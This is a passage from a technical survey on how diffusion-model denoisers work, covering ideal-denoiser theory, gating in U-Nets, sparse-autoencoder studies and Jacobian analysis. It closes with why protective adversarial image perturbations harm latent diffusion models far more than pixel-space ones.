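There are theoretical reasons to expect a good denoiser to adapt like this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, derived the ideal denoiser for images that belong to one of several classes, each with its own small set of patterns. In the simplest case, every class has a single pattern, all classes are equally likely and αₜ = 1. If aₗ is the strength of pattern l in the noisy image, the ideal clean estimate multiplies it by

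wₗ / (1 + σₜ²), where wₗ = exp(gₗ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ) and gₗ = aₗ² / (2σₜ²(1 + σₜ²))

The weight wₗ is the probability that the image belongs to class l. At σₜ = 0.5, the denoiser keeps 77 per cent of the first pattern and 3 per cent of the second in an image with pattern strengths of 1.5 and 0.5. If the strengths are reversed, the percentages swap. At σₜ = 2, it keeps about 10 per cent of both patterns in either image, because the noise hides the class. The ideal mix therefore varies most from image to image when the noise is light enough to reveal the class.

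*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) models an image as a hierarchy, with coarse and fine levels that Li and colleagues' classes lack. The class determines the parts, and the parts determine the details. Belief propagation, an algorithm that denoises such data optimally, passes evidence up from the details to the class and then back down, combining the two streams at each level. A U-Net has a similar layout, with skip connections that bring the upward evidence to the downward pass. The paper leaves open whether trained U-Nets learn this algorithm.

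A much simpler denoiser does use gating that researchers can inspect. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that describes an image as a sum of edge-like patterns. The model repeatedly updates each pattern's strength based on how well the pattern matches the noisy image and how much other active patterns support or inhibit it. It then subtracts a threshold and sets negative strengths to zero. After the model was trained on natural scenes, patterns that lined up along a contour supported one another. A version without these links filled empty, noisy areas with false edges. The links also gained influence as the noise increased.

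In the model trained on faces, about 30 per cent of the units had almost no visible pattern of their own. Removing them sharply reduced denoising accuracy at high noise, and the model no longer coordinated distant parts of the face. These units appear to serve a function that the coarser levels of a U-Net could perform.

The model denoised about as accurately as a U-Net with the same number of parameters. Yun and colleagues think standard diffusion networks probably perform similar computations, but comparable accuracy does not show that they use the same mechanism. Kadkhodaie co-authored both studies, so they are not fully independent support for the gating interpretation.

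At first sight, Lei, Wu and Chu (2026), in *Let The Pixels Through*, contradict that interpretation. They argue that the usual way of merging skip and backbone features, stacking them and applying a linear map, lacks a gate. Their point concerns the merging step alone, and an activation function after it can still act as one. They did find that adding an explicit gate helps. In a transformer with U-Net-style skip connections, they multiplied the skip features by values computed from the backbone features:

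update = W₁(W₂h ⊙ SiLU(W₃z))

Here h stands for the skip features, z for the backbone features, and the W's for learned matrices, while ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. With the new block, the Fréchet inception distance on ImageNet fell from 52.1 to 41.2. This suggests that ordinary layers do not gate as well as they could, although the block's extra parameters may account for part of the gain.

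### Evidence from text-to-image models

Two studies of larger models use sparse autoencoders to identify what the models' features represent. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries often correspond to recognisable properties, such as an animal's pose.

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, so that differences in activity came from the pictures, not the text. It trained a separate autoencoder for each of several layers. With pictures of pets at timestep 25, dictionary entries for the middle block responded to coarse arrangements, such as dogs in profile. Entries for the second upsampling block responded to particular breeds, and those for the third to textures such as grass.

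To measure how closely an entry followed the class labels, the team took the ten images that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers. The table gives the averages at timestep 25. Lower values mean the entries are more specific to a class.

| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle block | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First upsampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
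| Second upsampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third upsampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The measure is crude because the class numbers are largely arbitrary, but a second test confirms the result for pets. A small classifier recognised the breed with 89 per cent accuracy from the second upsampling block's features and 70 per cent from the middle block's. For the other two datasets, the middle block's features were the most class-specific. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to tell a ship from an elephant, while telling similar breeds apart requires finer detail.

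The best timestep also varied, at 25 for the pet breeds and 200 for Caltech-101. Li and colleagues suggest that intermediate noise can work best because some noise makes the ideal denoiser discard details unrelated to the class, but too much hides the class itself.

Noise also affects some models more than others. When Kim and colleagues raised the timestep from 25 to 200, breed classification accuracy from the middle block fell from 70 to 68 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 61 to 54 per cent in DeepFloyd-IF, a pixel-space model. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' finding of stability may therefore hold less strongly in some larger networks, although classification accuracy and cosine similarity measure different things.

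In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) followed features through the generation of an image. They trained one dictionary of 10,240 entries on four attention blocks of SDXL across all 50 sampling steps, which makes it possible to compare the same feature in different parts of the network. They found the entries for a concept such as "horse" by comparing activations for matched prompts with and without the concept.

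Early in sampling, most of the activity for a typical concept was in the downsampling block. That block remained the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share generally fell while the shares of the middle block and the later upsampling block rose. Within the downsampling block, the average overlap between a concept's top five entries and those at the first step also fell, from 0.746 to 0.485. All four blocks have feature maps of the same shape, so the change in shares is a shift toward later blocks in the network and does not show a transfer from coarse to fine resolution.

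The entries also depended on the random noise from which generation started. When Lei and Yao kept the prompts but changed the noise, the overlap between the top-ten lists for the same concept was 0.525, or about seven shared entries out of ten. Part of that variation may come from the method, because the overlap was 0.737 for separate dictionaries trained on a one-step version of the model. Lei and Yao attribute the difference to random variation that accumulates over 50 steps.

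Removing the identified features changed what the model drew. Of 139 generated images in which a detector had found nudity, only one still triggered the detector after the removal. However, the dictionary leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in activity unexplained, and the prompt varies along with the image, so the study cannot isolate how the network adapts to the image alone.

### How to measure each level's share

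As with the spectra of features, channel activity alone does not determine a level's share of the predicted noise. Several studies come close to measuring contributions, but none measures the share of each resolution level image by image:

- *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) removes small groups of parameters from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measures the effect on particular concepts.
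- *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) compares pairs of generated images and estimates the importance of 1,375 model components. It then swaps components between the two and checks whether an attribute of the image changes. The components are not grouped by resolution.
- Lei and colleagues measure the size of their gated skip update relative to the backbone features. The ratio falls as the noise increases, which fits the idea that detail from the input is less useful then. But they average it over 1,000 samples at each noise level, and their network is a transformer.

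An ablation experiment could provide the missing evidence. A U-Net might, for example, have skip connections at 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 and a middle block at 8×8. For a chosen image and timestep, an experimenter would replace the features from one or more of these four sources with those from another image at the same timestep. Borrowed features are preferable to zeros, which the network may never have encountered in training. The experimenter would run the network once for each of the 16 combinations of original and borrowed features and record the error in the predicted noise.

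The effect of replacing one source depends on which others have already been replaced. The Shapley value, a measure of fair share from game theory, averages each source's effect over all possible orders of replacement. Suppose there are only two sources, and the error is 0.10 with both intact, 0.30 without the original skip features, 0.16 without the original backbone features, and 0.50 without either. Replacing the skip features adds 0.20 if done first and 0.34 if done second, an average of 0.27. The average for the backbone features is 0.13. The two averages add up to the full increase of 0.40, and the skip features' share is about two-thirds.

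If the second image had different noise, replacing the finest skip features would disrupt the copying of noise from input to output, and those features would probably receive a very large share at every high timestep. Adding the same noise to both images would leave most of that copying intact and isolate the effect of image content. Repeating the test with several noise samples and several replacement images would show whether the shares vary more between images than between repeated measurements of the same image.

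The same runs could test the gating hypothesis. Let s and b be the skip and backbone features of one image, and s′ and b′ those of the other. If the two sources simply added up, this combination of noise predictions would be zero:

ε̂(s, b) − ε̂(s′, b) − ε̂(s, b′) + ε̂(s′, b′)

A value far from zero would mean that the effect of the skip features depends on the backbone features. If gating occurs, the values should be largest where only one of the two images contains a contour, because the coarse features there would let a fine edge through in that image and suppress it in the other.

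## What do gradients of the predicted noise reveal?

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to the input, so derivatives describe a U-Net's response to them more directly than swapping features between images, which tests large internal changes. For an ideal denoiser of Gaussian data, the predicted noise is most sensitive to fine patterns and the clean estimate to coarse ones, so an attack that raises the noise-prediction error should favour fine detail. Trained networks show part of this behaviour, but the patterns they preserve follow each image's contours, and their derivatives differ measurably from the ideal denoiser's.

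### The two Jacobians of an ideal denoiser

The denoiser Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to its noisy input. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output value i per unit change in input value j. A 64×64 colour image has 12,288 values, so its Jacobian has about 151 million entries. The predicted noise and the clean estimate each have their own Jacobian.

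Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, prove the formula for the clean estimate. The ideal estimate x̂₀ is an average over clean images, each weighted by its probability p(x₀ | xₜ), and only these probabilities depend on the noisy image. Bayes' rule splits their logarithm into three terms:

log p(x₀ | xₜ) = log p(xₜ | x₀) + log p(x₀) − log pₜ(xₜ)

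The first term has the gradient (αₜx₀ − xₜ)/σₜ² with respect to xₜ, because the added noise is Gaussian. The second does not depend on xₜ. By Tweedie's formula, the gradient of log pₜ(xₜ) is (αₜx̂₀ − xₜ)/σₜ². Subtracting leaves

∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ) = (αₜ/σₜ²)(x₀ − x̂₀)

A small change in the noisy image therefore makes a clean image more probable if that image differs from the average in the direction of the change. Multiplying each clean image by the change in its probability and adding up gives the Jacobian of the clean estimate:

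∂x̂₀/∂xₜ = (αₜ/σₜ²) Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

The posterior covariance, Cov(x₀ | xₜ), describes how the clean images that could have produced xₜ differ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of individual pixel values, and its off-diagonal entries show which values vary together. The clean estimate therefore responds most strongly in the directions where the clean image is most uncertain given xₜ.

The predicted noise is ε̂ = (xₜ − αₜx̂₀)/σₜ. Differentiating this gives

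∂ε̂/∂xₜ = (1/σₜ)(I − (αₜ²/σₜ²) Cov(x₀ | xₜ))

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The minus sign means that a larger response in the clean estimate reduces the response in the predicted noise, at least until the second term exceeds the first.

At a fixed timestep, αₜ and σₜ are constants, so the derivatives depend on the image only through the covariance. This effect can be large, as in Buchanan and colleagues' example of a one-number "image" that is either +1 or −1. With αₜ = 1 and σₜ = 0.3, the posterior variance is 1 − x̂₀². If the noisy value is 0, +1 and −1 are equally likely, the variance is 1, and the clean estimate changes by 11.1 per unit change in the input. If the noisy value is 0.5, the image is almost certainly +1 and the derivative drops to 0.0007. The derivative of the predicted noise is −33.7 at 0 and 3.3 at 0.5. The denoiser's output can therefore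 be far more sensitive to changes in an input that lies between two plausible images than in one that clearly belongs to either.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Gaussian data remove this dependence on the input but separate the scales clearly. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the Jacobian of the clean estimate in closed form for αₜ = 1, and it is the same for every noisy image. With general weights, a pattern of variance λ has these gains, or changes in output per unit change in the noisy input:

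gain of the clean estimate = αₜλ / (αₜ²λ + σₜ²)

gain of the predicted noise = σₜ / (αₜ²λ + σₜ²)

For example, when αₜ² = σₜ² = 0.5, the clean estimate has a gain of 1.40 for a coarse pattern of variance 100 and 0.014 for a fine pattern of variance 0.01. The predicted noise has a gain of 0.014 for the coarse pattern and 1.40 for the fine one.

A perturbation of the clean image shrinks by the factor αₜ before it reaches the denoiser. If a fine perturbation has size 1 after shrinking, it changes the ideal denoiser's predicted noise by 0.99 and its clean estimate by only 0.01, so the denoiser treats it almost entirely as noise. A coarse perturbation of the same size has the opposite effect, changing the clean estimate by 0.99.

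Between these extremes, the gains change gradually. For Gaussian data whose power falls with frequency f as C/fᵃ, *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) gives the ideal filter as C/(C + σ²fᵃ). In pixel space, this Wiener filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Each row of the clean estimate's Jacobian contains the same weights, shifted to a different position. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses the radius of this average to estimate how large a neighborhood a denoiser needs around each pixel. It also notes that real images have longer-range dependencies, which a Gaussian model misses.

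### From the Jacobian to an attack

An attack such as AdvDM raises the squared error of the predicted noise. For one timestep and one noise sample, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the perturbation δ:

∇δ ‖ε̂ − ε‖² = 2αₜ (∂ε̂/∂xₜ)ᵀ (ε̂ − ε)

The superscript T marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Multiplying the Jacobian by an input change estimates how the output will change, while multiplying its transpose by an output error shows which input changes would increase that error. Software can compute both products without storing the full Jacobian. For a latent diffusion model, the gradient is also multiplied by the transpose of the image encoder's Jacobian.

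The gradient depends on both the error and the Jacobian. In the Gaussian example, the ideal noise prediction has its largest error in the coarse pattern, where the strong image signal makes the noise hard to detect, while its Jacobian is largest for the fine pattern. The table gives the size of each factor for patterns one standard deviation from their mean, leaving out the common factor 2αₜ.

| Quantity | Coarse pattern (variance 100) | Fine pattern (variance 0.01) |
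|---|---|---|
| Gain of the predicted noise | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| Typical error for one noise sample | 0.995 | 0.099 |
| Typical gradient for one noise sample | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Error after averaging over noise | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Gradient after averaging over noise | 0.0014 | 0.14 |

For a single noise sample, the gradient for the fine pattern is 10 times larger than for the coarse one. Averaging over many noise samples raises this ratio to 100, because most of the coarse error is random and cancels out, whereas the fine error comes mainly from the image itself. In this example, the averaged gradient strengthens fine patterns that the image already contains.

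The calculation also suggests that light noise matters more than heavy noise. For the fine pattern, the averaged gradient is almost 70 times larger at αₜ² = 0.9 than at αₜ² = 0.1. AdvDM's update rule removes much of the effect of that difference, since each step moves every colour value by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size.

Raising the noise-prediction error therefore favours fine detail when the data are Gaussian and the denoiser is ideal. The conclusion is weaker for real images for at least one reason. As the +1 or −1 example shows, the predicted noise can be extremely sensitive to the input when the input is almost equally consistent with different clean signals, and in a photograph those alternatives may differ in coarse structure.

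### Following the gradient through a U-Net

The Jacobian combines the effects of all routes through the network. A toy U-Net with two resolution levels illustrates how those effects could separate, but it does not model any trained network.

The input is a block of four pixels, x₁ to x₄. The lower level holds their average, c. The skip connection carries the detail dᵢ = xᵢ − c, and a gate g(c) controls how much of that detail enters the predicted noise:

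ε̂ᵢ = g(c) dᵢ + k c

Here k is the weight of the coarse feature. With g = 1.40 and k = 0.014, this network reproduces the two gains of the Gaussian example. To imitate a network that recognises real texture, let g fall when the coarse feature indicates that the detail belongs to the image. The derivative then has three terms:

∂ε̂ᵢ/∂xⱼ = g(c)([i = j] − 1/4) + k/4 + g′(c) dᵢ/4

The bracket [i = j] equals 1 when i and j are the same pixel and 0 otherwise, and g′ is the slope of the gate.

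The first term is the skip route, which does not respond to a change that is the same for all four pixels. The second is the coarse route, which responds only to the average. The third arises because a change in the average also changes the gate. Suppose the details are 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, the slope of the gate is −1, and all four pixels rise by 0.1. The coarse route adds 0.0014 to each output. The gate falls by 0.1, which changes the outputs by −0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and −0.03. The uniform change in the input therefore produces a fine pattern in the predicted noise that is about 20 times larger than the direct coarse effect. An attack could influence fine output through a coarse feature, even if the coarse route itself is weak.

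Average pooling also shrinks the gradient during backpropagation, since each of the four pooled pixels receives a quarter of the gradient at the coarse feature. After three halvings of the resolution, each coarse position covers 64 pixels and each pixel receives 1/64 of the gradient, so a coarse gradient of 0.5 becomes 0.008 per pixel. If the skip route contributes gradients that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, those determine the sign at every pixel. An attack that uses only the signs, as projected gradient ascent usually does, then ignores the coarse gradient. A coarse perturbation is not inherently weak under a per-pixel limit, however, because moving all 64 pixels by 1/255 in the same direction moves their average by the full 1/255. An attacker who wants a coarse perturbation may have to remove the fine gradients first.

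Real U-Nets separate scales less cleanly, because their coarse features can respond to fine patterns too. Gates made from ReLU units are also either open or closed, so their slope is zero except where a perturbation switches a unit on or off.

The sparse-coding denoiser of Yun and colleagues allows a related exact split. Its Jacobian contains a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which of the denoiser's edge-like patterns are active for the current image. A small input change has no effect if it matches only inactive patterns. If it matches an active pattern, it passes to the output and spreads to other active patterns in rounds, which correspond to successive terms of an infinite series. However, the model has no separate resolution levels.

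The closest measurement for a trained U-Net is in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), which differentiates the middle block's features with respect to the noisy input. The full matrix of derivatives would be too large, so the method first sums the features over positions. It then measures an input change by how far it moves these summed features, and uses the result to find directions for editing images. The method does not cover the route from the middle block to the predicted noise, so it does not show how much of the output's sensitivity comes from the coarsest level.

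### How trained Jacobians differ from the ideal

A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector is an input pattern that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue. The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser's clean estimate must therefore also be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.

Hen and colleagues tested the Jacobian of a U-Net that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on 256×256 ImageNet pictures. They used 50 images at each timestep and estimated the asymmetry by comparing the effects of the Jacobian and its transpose on ten random vectors. The Jacobian was clearly asymmetric, and its symmetric part had negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue means that adding some pattern to the input reduces that pattern in the clean estimate, which never happens with an ideal denoiser.

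The test was repeated on artificial data to rule out a measurement fault. The data came from eight Gaussian clusters in 256 dimensions, for which the ideal Jacobian is known. A small network trained on these data also violated both properties. Training optimizes the accuracy of a network's outputs but does not directly constrain their derivatives, so a network can denoise well and still have a poor Jacobian.

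According to *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), a symmetric Jacobian guarantees that a function is the gradient of a scalar quantity, provided its domain has a suitable shape. The ideal noise prediction is such a gradient because it is proportional to the score. A network with an asymmetric Jacobian does not correspond exactly to the score of any probability density. For an attacker, the asymmetry means that the input patterns with the greatest effect can differ from the output patterns they produce.

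Denoisers vary in how far they depart from symmetry. *Net2Net* (2025) compares six image-restoration methods at one noise level and finds that DRUNet, which has a U-Net design, is the closest to symmetric. DRUNet is not a diffusion model, so this result does not carry over to networks that generate images, but it shows that a U-Net design alone does not cause strong asymmetry.

If the only possible clean images were those in the training set, the ideal denoiser would average complete training images and could never produce a new one. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that, over part of the noise range, trained networks instead behave more like averages over small square patches of the training images. The best-fitting patches became smaller as the noise fell, which means that each output pixel depends on fewer and closer input pixels, much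 as the Wiener filter predicts.

The clean estimate's Jacobian can be computed from a noise predictor's as (I − σₜ ∂ε̂/∂xₜ)/αₜ, but this multiplies any error by σₜ/αₜ, just as converting the predictions themselves does. Under Ho and colleagues' schedule, that factor exceeds 100 at timestep 1,000. When the noise is heavy, an accurate gradient of the predicted noise can therefore give a useless gradient of the clean estimate.

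Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, tested what happens when a sampler relies on such gradients. They trained three small networks of the same design, one to predict the noise, one the clean data, and one the difference between the two. The data lay close to two crossing lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. During sampling, a classifier's gradient, computed through the clean estimate, steered the samples towards a chosen class. In 512 dimensions, 93.3 per cent of samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted clean data, 21.5 per cent when it predicted the difference, and 0.5 per cent when it predicted noise. Errors in the estimates also contributed to the gap, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the derivatives.

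### The patterns that a trained denoiser keeps

Even an imperfect Jacobian shows which patterns a network preserves in a given picture. *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023) computed the Jacobian's eigenvectors for small U-Nets that output the clean image. The main example was a network with 7.6 million parameters, trained on 100,000 face photographs of 80×80 pixels.

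These networks contain no additive constants, so the output equals the Jacobian times the noisy input y. If the Jacobian is also treated as symmetric, which the authors describe as approximately true, the clean estimate is

x̂₀(y) = Σₖ λₖ(y) ⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩ eₖ(y)

The network computes the strength ⟨y, eₖ⟩ of each eigenvector eₖ in the noisy image, multiplies the eigenvector by this strength and by its eigenvalue λₖ, and adds the results. This resembles the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data, except that the network's eigenvectors and eigenvalues both depend on the image.

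For a noisy face, the leading eigenvectors were waves that ran along the face's contours and across its smooth regions. Their frequency rose as their eigenvalues fell. The paper calls these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Most of the clean image's content lay in the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

This refines the division into coarse and fine. A pattern that varies slowly along an edge can still change sharply across it, so the denoiser can preserve a sharp edge while removing equally sharp grain from a plain background. A perturbation that shifts or strengthens an existing edge should therefore survive better in the clean estimate than one of the same size and frequency in a smooth area. This is an inference from the eigenvectors, as the study did not test adversarial perturbations.

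The predicted noise changes most in the directions in which the clean estimate changes least. For αₜ = 1, its gain along an eigenvector is (1 − λₖ)/σₜ. At a noise level of σₜ = 0.15, this gain is 0.33 for a pattern with λₖ = 0.95 and 6.6 for one with λₖ = 0.01.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues then tested whether the patterns come from the data or from the network. They trained a U-Net on pictures of a disk that varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, foreground brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would preserve only the five patterns that correspond to these changes. The trained network preserved these five, but also waves along the edge of the disk and in the background, which grew in number as the noise fell. As a result, its denoising was worse than optimal. Performance also fell substantially when the team rearranged the pixels of all face images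 in the same random way, which destroys the link between neighbouring pixels. The U-Net evidently favours wave-like patterns even when they don't suit the data. These extra patterns could weaken purification, because a perturbation made of them would pass through a denoiser that should remove it.

Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learned almost the same denoising function. Their Jacobians may therefore be similar too, although similar outputs do not guarantee similar derivatives. If the Jacobians are similar, a perturbation computed on one network would be more likely to work on the other.

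Yun and colleagues took a diffusion model trained on natural images and gave it a picture of many short line segments, some of which lined up to suggest a longer contour. The leading eigenvectors spread the aligned segments into a continuous line. The sensitive directions thus lead towards variants of the input that are more plausible under the model.

### Leading eigenvalues and image quality

In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) found that the largest eigenvalues of a denoiser's Jacobian are larger in better models. One might expect them to be smaller if small changes in the input can destabilise a denoiser. They compared three versions of SiT, a transformer that denoises latents of 256×256 ImageNet pictures: a small model, a much larger one, and the larger one with an improved training method.

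At each of 19 noise levels, they took 100 validation images and estimated the ten leading eigenvalues of the clean estimate's Jacobian. The method starts with ten random directions and repeats two operations ten times:

1. Move the noisy latent a short way along each direction and record how the clean estimate changes. This finite difference approximates the product of the Jacobian and the direction.
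2. Replace the ten directions with the recorded changes, after making them perpendicular to one another and rescaling them to length 1.

Repetition amplifies the directions with the largest responses, so the ten directions converge on the leading eigenvectors. The procedure needs only ordinary runs of the network.

Ranking the models by eigenvalue gave the same order as ranking them by image quality. The small model had the smallest eigenvalues, and the model with improved training had the largest. The differences were clearest at high and intermediate noise and grew when the models used guidance towards an image class. Mean squared denoising error did not reliably distinguish the models.

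The covariance formula suggests an explanation, since a large eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the possible clean images differ widely. Graikos and colleagues suggest that the small model returns similar images for all nearby inputs, while the better models turn small input differences into distinct, sharper images. Sensitivity in a few directions can therefore be a sign that a model has learned how real images vary. Training to raise the leading eigenvalues also improved image quality, up to a point.

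A model with large eigenvalues can still generate poorly. According to the paper, this could happen if the model had memorised images for every class. The paper's main comparison covers only three models, all of them transformers. In a smaller check, a U-Net with 30 million parameters had eigenvalues comparable to those of a transformer of similar size, but one U-Net is not enough to show that eigenvalues are linked to quality in U-Nets generally.

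These results also concern the clean estimate, and the eigenvectors describe random image variation rather than attacks. A better generator may well be easier to disturb along its leading directions, but the results do not show whether an optimised perturbation of the original picture would align with them.

### Row sums and memorised regions

A row sum of the Jacobian measures how one output value responds when a whole input channel becomes slightly brighter. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) uses row sums to find regions that a diffusion model has copied from its training data. The paper multiplies the clean estimate by αₜ before differentiating, so its Jacobian is I − σₜ ∂ε̂/∂xₜ.

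Earlier work used the diagonal of the Jacobian, which shows how each output value responds to the input value at the same position. In a copied region, the diagonal entries are close to zero because the model returns stored content regardless of the input. But they are also small in an ordinary patch of sky, because if a denoiser averages N similar pixels, each pixel contributes only 1/N to its own estimate. The sum of each row separates the two cases, since the N contributions add up to 1 in the sky and to 0 in the copied region.

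The paper makes this exact for a region of N pixels with the same unknown brightness, which has variance τ² before the model sees the noisy image. The row sum of the ideal denoiser is then

g = Nαₜ²τ² / (σₜ² + Nαₜ²τ²)

For N = 64 and αₜ² = σₜ² = 0.5, a variance of 0.1 gives a row sum of 0.86. If the model has stored the region and the variance is only 0.001, the row sum is 0.06. Both values approach 0 under very heavy noise and 1 under very light noise, so they differ most at intermediate noise levels.

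Mahajan and colleagues checked this by computing complete Jacobians for two trained models at an intermediate noise level. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net and has 16,384 latent values per image. The other model is a transformer with 4,096 latent values per image, trained on pictures of faces, some of which the team had watermarked. The table gives the median row sums.

| Region | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (U-Net) | Face model (transformer) |
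|---|---|---|
| Images without copied content | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Uncopied part of partly copied images | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Copied part (template or watermark) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

In the transformer, each row for an ordinary image was a smoothing filter concentrated around one position. Such a filter preserves uniform brightness and weakens rapid variation, as the Gaussian example predicts for the clean estimate.

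The row sum also located copied regions better than the diagonal did. On partly copied Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.969 with row sums and 0.768 with the diagonal. Plain backgrounds can still cause false alarms, because the model may predict them confidently without having copied them, so the method first checks whether an image contains any copied content.

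These figures are a rare measurement of how a trained U-Net's predicted noise responds to a coarse pattern, in this case uniform brightening. The response is (1 − row sum)/σₜ. Using the medians for Stable Diffusion, it is 0.12/σₜ in ordinary images and 0.59/σₜ in copied templates. The weak response in ordinary images fits the Gaussian example, in which the noise predictor barely responds to strong coarse patterns. The response is about five times larger in copied regions because the model treats any departure from its stored content as noise.

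The method Mahajan and colleagues use to test uniform brightening, the coarsest pattern, could also test finer ones. It needs only two runs of the network per channel, one with the latent slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker. Replacing the uniform change with stripes of increasing frequency would measure how the noise gain depends on scale for each image and timestep. It would also show directly whether trained U-Nets favour fine patterns as strongly as the ideal denoiser does.

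## Why is the U-Net hard to fool when latent diffusion models are easy to fool?

Much of the weakness of latent diffusion models comes from the image encoder, which can turn a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the latent. Attacks that act directly on the latent, or on pixel-space models, have mostly failed. But nearly all of them were designed to raise the error of the predicted noise, and patterns that the denoiser removes can also raise that error. An attack on the U-Net's internal features disrupts pixel-space models much more, so the denoiser is less robust than the early failures suggested.

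### Where the damage enters a latent diffusion model

*Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined three protective perturbations: AdvDM, which raises the noise-prediction error; PhotoGuard, which pushes the latent towards that of a target picture; and Mist, which does both. Each could change every colour value by up to 16/255. With pixels and latents on a common scale, the largest change in the latent was up to about ten times the largest change in the pixels.

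The team passed perturbed pictures through the image encoder and decoder without denoising to see how much the denoiser added to the damage. The reconstructions showed much the same blur, coloured patterns or traces of the target picture as the edited images. PhotoGuard, which never uses the denoiser, also did more damage than AdvDM. At the weakest editing strength, the Fréchet inception distance was 62 for edits of clean pictures, 252 with AdvDM and 342 with PhotoGuard.

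AdvDM works even without the denoiser's derivatives. Xue and colleagues replaced the denoiser Jacobian in its gradient with the identity matrix, which cut the computing time from about 65 to 30 seconds and halved the memory use but barely changed the distance (243 instead of 252). This does not prove that the denoiser's response is irrelevant, because for fine patterns the ideal noise predictor's Jacobian is itself close to a multiple of the identity, and scaling the gradient has little effect on an update that uses only its sign.

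In the most direct test, Xue and colleagues bypassed the encoder and changed the latent itself to raise the noise-prediction error. Each latent value could change by up to 0.5, nearly ten times the pixel-space limit on the common scale, yet the predicted noise still looked reasonable. With even larger limits, the edited images still resembled the pictures decoded from the perturbed latents. The evidence that these attacks failed comes from example pictures, not scores.

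*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar attack on fine-tuning, in which someone trains Stable Diffusion further on a few pictures of one person. The attack perturbed the latents directly, by up to 16/255 per value. The decoded pictures had an odd change of style, but the fine-tuned model reproduced them with little further damage. This test is weaker than the one with a limit of 0.5, because an attack through the encoder can move the latent much further than 16/255.

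### How an encoder can shrink a change and still amplify it

A later measurement seems to contradict the tenfold amplification. The image encoder of a latent diffusion model produces a mean and a variance for each latent value, and the latent is sampled randomly from the distribution they define. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Lipschitz constants of both outputs for five encoders. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the mean, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.88, so the encoder shrinks distances in that output. For the variance, it averaged 6.5, about eight times as large.

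The two results can both be true if the constants refer to straight-line distance, because the latent has far fewer values than the image. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 values, and its latent in Stable Diffusion has 16,384. If every colour value changes by d, the image moves a straight-line distance of d × √786,432, or about 887d. With Stable Diffusion 1's constant of 0.67, the latent can then move up to about 598d. This is a smaller total distance, but spread evenly over 16,384 values it is 4.7d per value, almost five times the change in each colour value. If the change is spread unevenly, some latent values move further.

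Even so, the perturbation leaves most of the picture's content in the latent, despite adding a large disturbance. Qiu and colleagues compared latents for 24 protection methods and found that those of protected pictures remained much more similar to the latents of the originals than to those of the intended decoys.

### Models without an image encoder

If the encoder is the weak point, the same attacks should fail on models that lack one. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested this with three latent and three pixel-space models. They perturbed images using the AdvDM loss, then edited them by adding noise and denoising. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance of the edited images for each limit on the perturbation. A large rise means the attack worked.

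| Model | Type | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

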